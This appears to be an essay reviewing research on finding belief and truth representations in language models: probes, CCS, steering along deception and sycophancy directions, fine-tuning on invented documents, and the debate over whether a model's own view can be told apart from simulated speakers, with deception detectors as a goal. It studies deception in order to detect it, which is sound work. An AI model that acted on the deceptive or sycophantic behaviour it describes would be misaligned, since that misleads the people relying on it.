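A belief should affect more than the answer to "is this true?" Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, illustrate how to test for this. Someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model would normally recommend the umbrella. Researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation to give advice.

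Li and colleagues' 2023 inference-time intervention was an early attempt to change what a model writes in this way. They wanted models to answer TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions more truthfully. As Bajwa and Poesio describe it, the method trains a logistic regression probe on each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer), then shifts the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes while the model writes. Li and colleagues compared directions from logistic regression, difference of means and CCS, and difference of means worked clearly best. But better TruthfulQA answers can't show that the direction represents truth, because pushing the model away from popular myths would also improve them.

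Bajwa and Poesio's 2026 experiments suggest that changing a model's judgement is quite different from changing its behaviour. They steered Llama-3.1-8B along directions for deception, sycophancy, and whether a situation has serious consequences. They used Marks and Tegmark's formula to measure whether this changed the model's yes-no judgement of a conversation. They also had the steered model write replies, which another language model rated from 1 to 10 for the behaviour in question.

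For deception, steering along the difference-of-means direction at twice the standard strength had an effect of 1.53 on the model's judgement in conversations like those in the training data. The effect fell to 0.35 in role-play conversations. The deception rating of the model's own replies changed little, by at most 1.3 points from 6.7. For serious situations, steering had an effect of 1.34 on judgement in unfamiliar conversations, but the rating of the replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On familiar prompts, that rating rose from 4.08 to 7.54, so steering can change behaviour, at least close to the training data.

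The two measures gave opposite results for sycophancy. Steering with the difference-of-means direction at the standard strength raised the sycophancy rating on maths questions from about 1 to 9.42, but it moved the model's yes-no judgement the wrong way, with an effect of −0.92. It also made the replies much less coherent.

These numbers are rough, since each rating is an average over only 24 replies and nobody compared the ratings with human ones. The deception direction came from instructions to be honest or deceptive, so it may have little to do with truth. Still, a change in a model's yes-no answers clearly isn't enough to show that a direction guides its behaviour.

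### Teaching a model a fictional world

Another way to study belief is to teach a model something and check whether a truth probe picks it up. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, did this with invented documents about why people use AI assistants. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of about 12,000 documents each. The sets differ on what most users want, so at most one can be right about the real world. In one set, most users want to help others, in another to exploit others, in the third to pursue their own legitimate goals, and in the fourth just to finish the task.

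The researchers had already found a truth direction in the original model with Bürger and colleagues' method, which separates truth from polarity. They found it using only statements about cities and Spanish words, and their negations. They then kept the direction fixed and measured where claims about AI users fell along it in each retrained model.

Each model's activations placed the account from its own training documents further towards "true" than the other three accounts. Negating the claims lowered the model's own account relative to the others in all 12 cases the researchers could test. The direction still separated true from false statements about ordinary facts, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00 on held-out statements.

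I think this is some of the best evidence that a truth direction can track what a model has learned, even when it is false. A measure of belief has to do this, because beliefs can be false. The negation result also makes it unlikely that the direction only detects which words often appear together. But the training documents repeat their account thousands of times, often as an established research finding, so a direction for "people generally say this" would give the same results.

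The training changed behaviour too. In one test, the model had $10 and could send some or all of it to another player, who received three times that amount and could return part of it. When the other player had a record of exploiting people, models trained on text about exploitative users sent almost nothing, while those trained on text about helpful users sent $4.30. But the models' predictions didn't always explain their behaviour. When the other player was an AI user with a generous record, both groups predicted they would get back about $15 if they sent everything, yet the models trained on exploitative users sent $3.70 and those trained on helpful users sent about $8.60.

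Retraining can change many things in a model, so the games don't show that the truth direction caused the difference in behaviour. Researchers could test this by pushing the activations along that direction and running the games again.

### A consistent story passes every logical test

CCS tries to identify truth by its logical properties, requiring a probe to handle "not" correctly. A stricter version could also require it to handle "and" and "or" correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even requiring a probe to obey all the laws of probability would rule out some candidates other than truth but still leave many.

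Stricter logical tests do rule out rivals such as "most people believe this". Suppose Ann and Ben believe claim A, while Ben and Cara believe claim B. Two of the three people believe each claim, but only Ben believes both, so the majority accepts A and B separately but rejects "A and B". A probe for majority opinion would therefore fail a test that requires accepting "A and B" whenever it accepts each claim.

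A direction that tracked "true in a certain fictional world" would pass every test of logical consistency. Imagine a world exactly like ours except that Paris is in Japan. In that world, every statement is still either true or false, its negation has the opposite truth value, and "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. Logic alone can't show that this isn't the real world, so someone has to check the facts.

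The outputs of CCS aren't degrees of belief, because its loss rewards probabilities near 0 and 1 however uncertain the model may be. Giving the two halves of a contrast pair probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 produces a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 produce a loss of 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that such a probe can at best show which statements a model accepts, not how confident it is. To study confidence, they suggest training and testing probes on prompts that describe games of chance, where the right probabilities are known. For example, if an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, the right probability for "the ball drawn is purple" is 0.4.

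### Why a text predictor might track truth

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in a language model at all. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words. Emily Bender and colleagues had called such models "stochastic parrots" a year earlier.

Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs accurate beliefs about companies to earn it. Similarly, keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text. They don't claim that it must, since forming beliefs doesn't help in some situations. They therefore regard the question as largely empirical.

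This seems right to me, but it only shows that tracking truth could be useful to a model. Tracking what people think also helps a model predict human text, and may often help more.

### Four conditions for belief

Economists can infer people's beliefs by offering them bets. Someone who would rather get a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. This doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and change a model's activations far more easily than anything in a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal representation belief-like.

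The first condition is accuracy, meaning that the representation should usually be right about things the model has had ample opportunity to learn. Otherwise, it couldn't help explain why the model performs so well. They compare this to interpreting an unknown language, where we assume at first that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it's raining. The condition doesn't apply to contested questions, so a model can have false beliefs and still meet it.

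Coherence means that the representation follows logic reasonably well and covers combinations of statements as well as single ones. It should also give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".

Uniformity means that one method of reading the representation works for every subject. A representation isn't uniform if "true" points one way for cities and the opposite way for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity mostly for practical reasons, because researchers who have to find the representation again for every topic can't use it on questions whose answers they don't know. They saw weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's finding that plain and negated statements can separate along different directions. Bürger and colleagues' account of negation further weakens that evidence.

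The last condition is use: the model must rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to write. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate why this matters with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew makes excellent forecasts by reversing them. The forecasts depend entirely on the tips, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his own tips. A probe can likewise turn a model's activations into correct answers that play no part in what the model does.

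Use is the hardest condition to test. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" next instead of "are". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict, because it depends on the model's goal. True beliefs are useful for both informing and deceiving people, but a model would write very different things in each case.

These conditions are a clear improvement on judging probes by accuracy alone. But I doubt they would rule out the most important rival for eliciting latent knowledge, a feature that represents what a well-informed person would say. That feature would be accurate on settled questions, reasonably coherent, and applicable to every subject. A model that has learned to imitate people would also use it constantly. Herrmann and Levinstein might accept this, since they mainly want to know when it's useful to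 talk about belief, but it's a serious problem for anyone who wants to find out something that no person knows.

### How many truth-like features are there?

In his account for alignment researchers, Burns hypothesized that a future language model that knows things people don't would consistently represent only a few truth-like features. It might often help the model to represent whether a claim is true and whether people would think so, but it would rarely help to represent what Bill Gates in particular would think.

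He next hypothesized that researchers could list these features, for example by finding one with CCS, then searching for another that isn't correlated with it, and so on. He also hypothesized that one feature on the list would be the model's own view.

If all of this is right, researchers only have to choose from a list of features. Picking one of eight takes three bits, and picking one of 1,024 takes ten, which Burns thought might still be manageable. To tell the model's view from human opinion, he suggested asking questions too hard for any person. A feature for "what people would say" should give a probability near 50% on these, while a feature for the model's own view should give one far from 50%.

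Burns supported the third hypothesis with a thought experiment. Suppose a prompt contains several questions that no person can answer, each followed by the correct answer. A good enough predictor should continue the pattern and answer the next question correctly, and representing what is true would help it do so. He put the chance that future models will represent truth in this way at about 75–80%, but most of that probability depended on researchers being able to adjust the prompt or the training if necessary.

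Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. They expect advanced models to simulate many speakers, possibly including other AI systems, and to represent what each one knows in much the same way. For instance, a misaligned system might have a detailed model of an aligned one. It might even simulate a near-copy of itself that is wrong about the question at hand, because imagining that you are wrong is a useful way to reason.

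This undermines Burns's method of choosing from the list. A simulated superhuman speaker would also be confident about questions that no person can answer, and its answers could be just as consistent as the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues add that some features may appear only with certain prompts, so a search with one prompt could miss the right one. They find it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of speakers they simulate, but they could not think of a way to exploit this.

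Some researchers go further and argue that a model trained only to predict human text has no view of its own and only simulates the people who might have written the text. If so, Burns's third hypothesis would fail for such models, however good the search was. Further training to act as a consistent assistant might change this.

There is little direct evidence on how many features there are. Roger's 20 perpendicular probes could all express the same feature, and the probes that matched Alice's opinion may only have detected a repeated word. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no solid evidence against Burns on this point. Their experiment to show that CCS can find other speakers' beliefs mostly failed, but most of them still put the probability that it can at 90–95%, and one put it at 75%.

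In December 2023, five researchers who had spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector with CCS said they were more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to directly help anyone carry out an alignment strategy. They were 70% confident that the same is true of the wider family of label-free methods based on consistency. Their experience gives these judgements some weight, but they aren't measurements, and the 70% figure leaves a considerable chance that a better method could help.

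### Which parts an experiment could settle

Researchers can now investigate how many truth-like features a model has. They could collect many probes that classify ordinary statements well and compare their outputs on prompts with different speakers. If the probes nearly always agree, they probably express one feature. If they split into groups that follow different speakers, Burns's short list starts to look unrealistic. This test can't prove that a list is complete, because another prompt might always reveal one more feature.

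Researchers can also test more thoroughly whether a model uses a truth direction by intervening on it during practical tasks, such as advising someone whether to take an umbrella. The intervention should change the model's advice in a sensible way, and intervening on a direction for likely text shouldn't have the same effect.

Researchers could adapt Kumar and colleagues' method to separate a model's own view from popular opinion. Suppose the training documents describe an invented river that flows north, but mention that most people living nearby think it flows south. A probe for popular opinion should then score "south" higher, while a probe for what the model has learned as fact should score "north" higher. The same design would work for expert opinion if the documents described scientists as mistaken. It avoids the usual difficulty with labels because the researchers invented the facts.

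Testing whether a probe has found the model's own view is much harder, because Cooney and colleagues found that few existing test models verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also raises the possibility that the evidence doesn't always determine what a model believes or wants. The hypothesis that a model holds a belief and the hypothesis that it is simulating a speaker who holds that belief might predict the same activations and behaviour in every test anyone can run.
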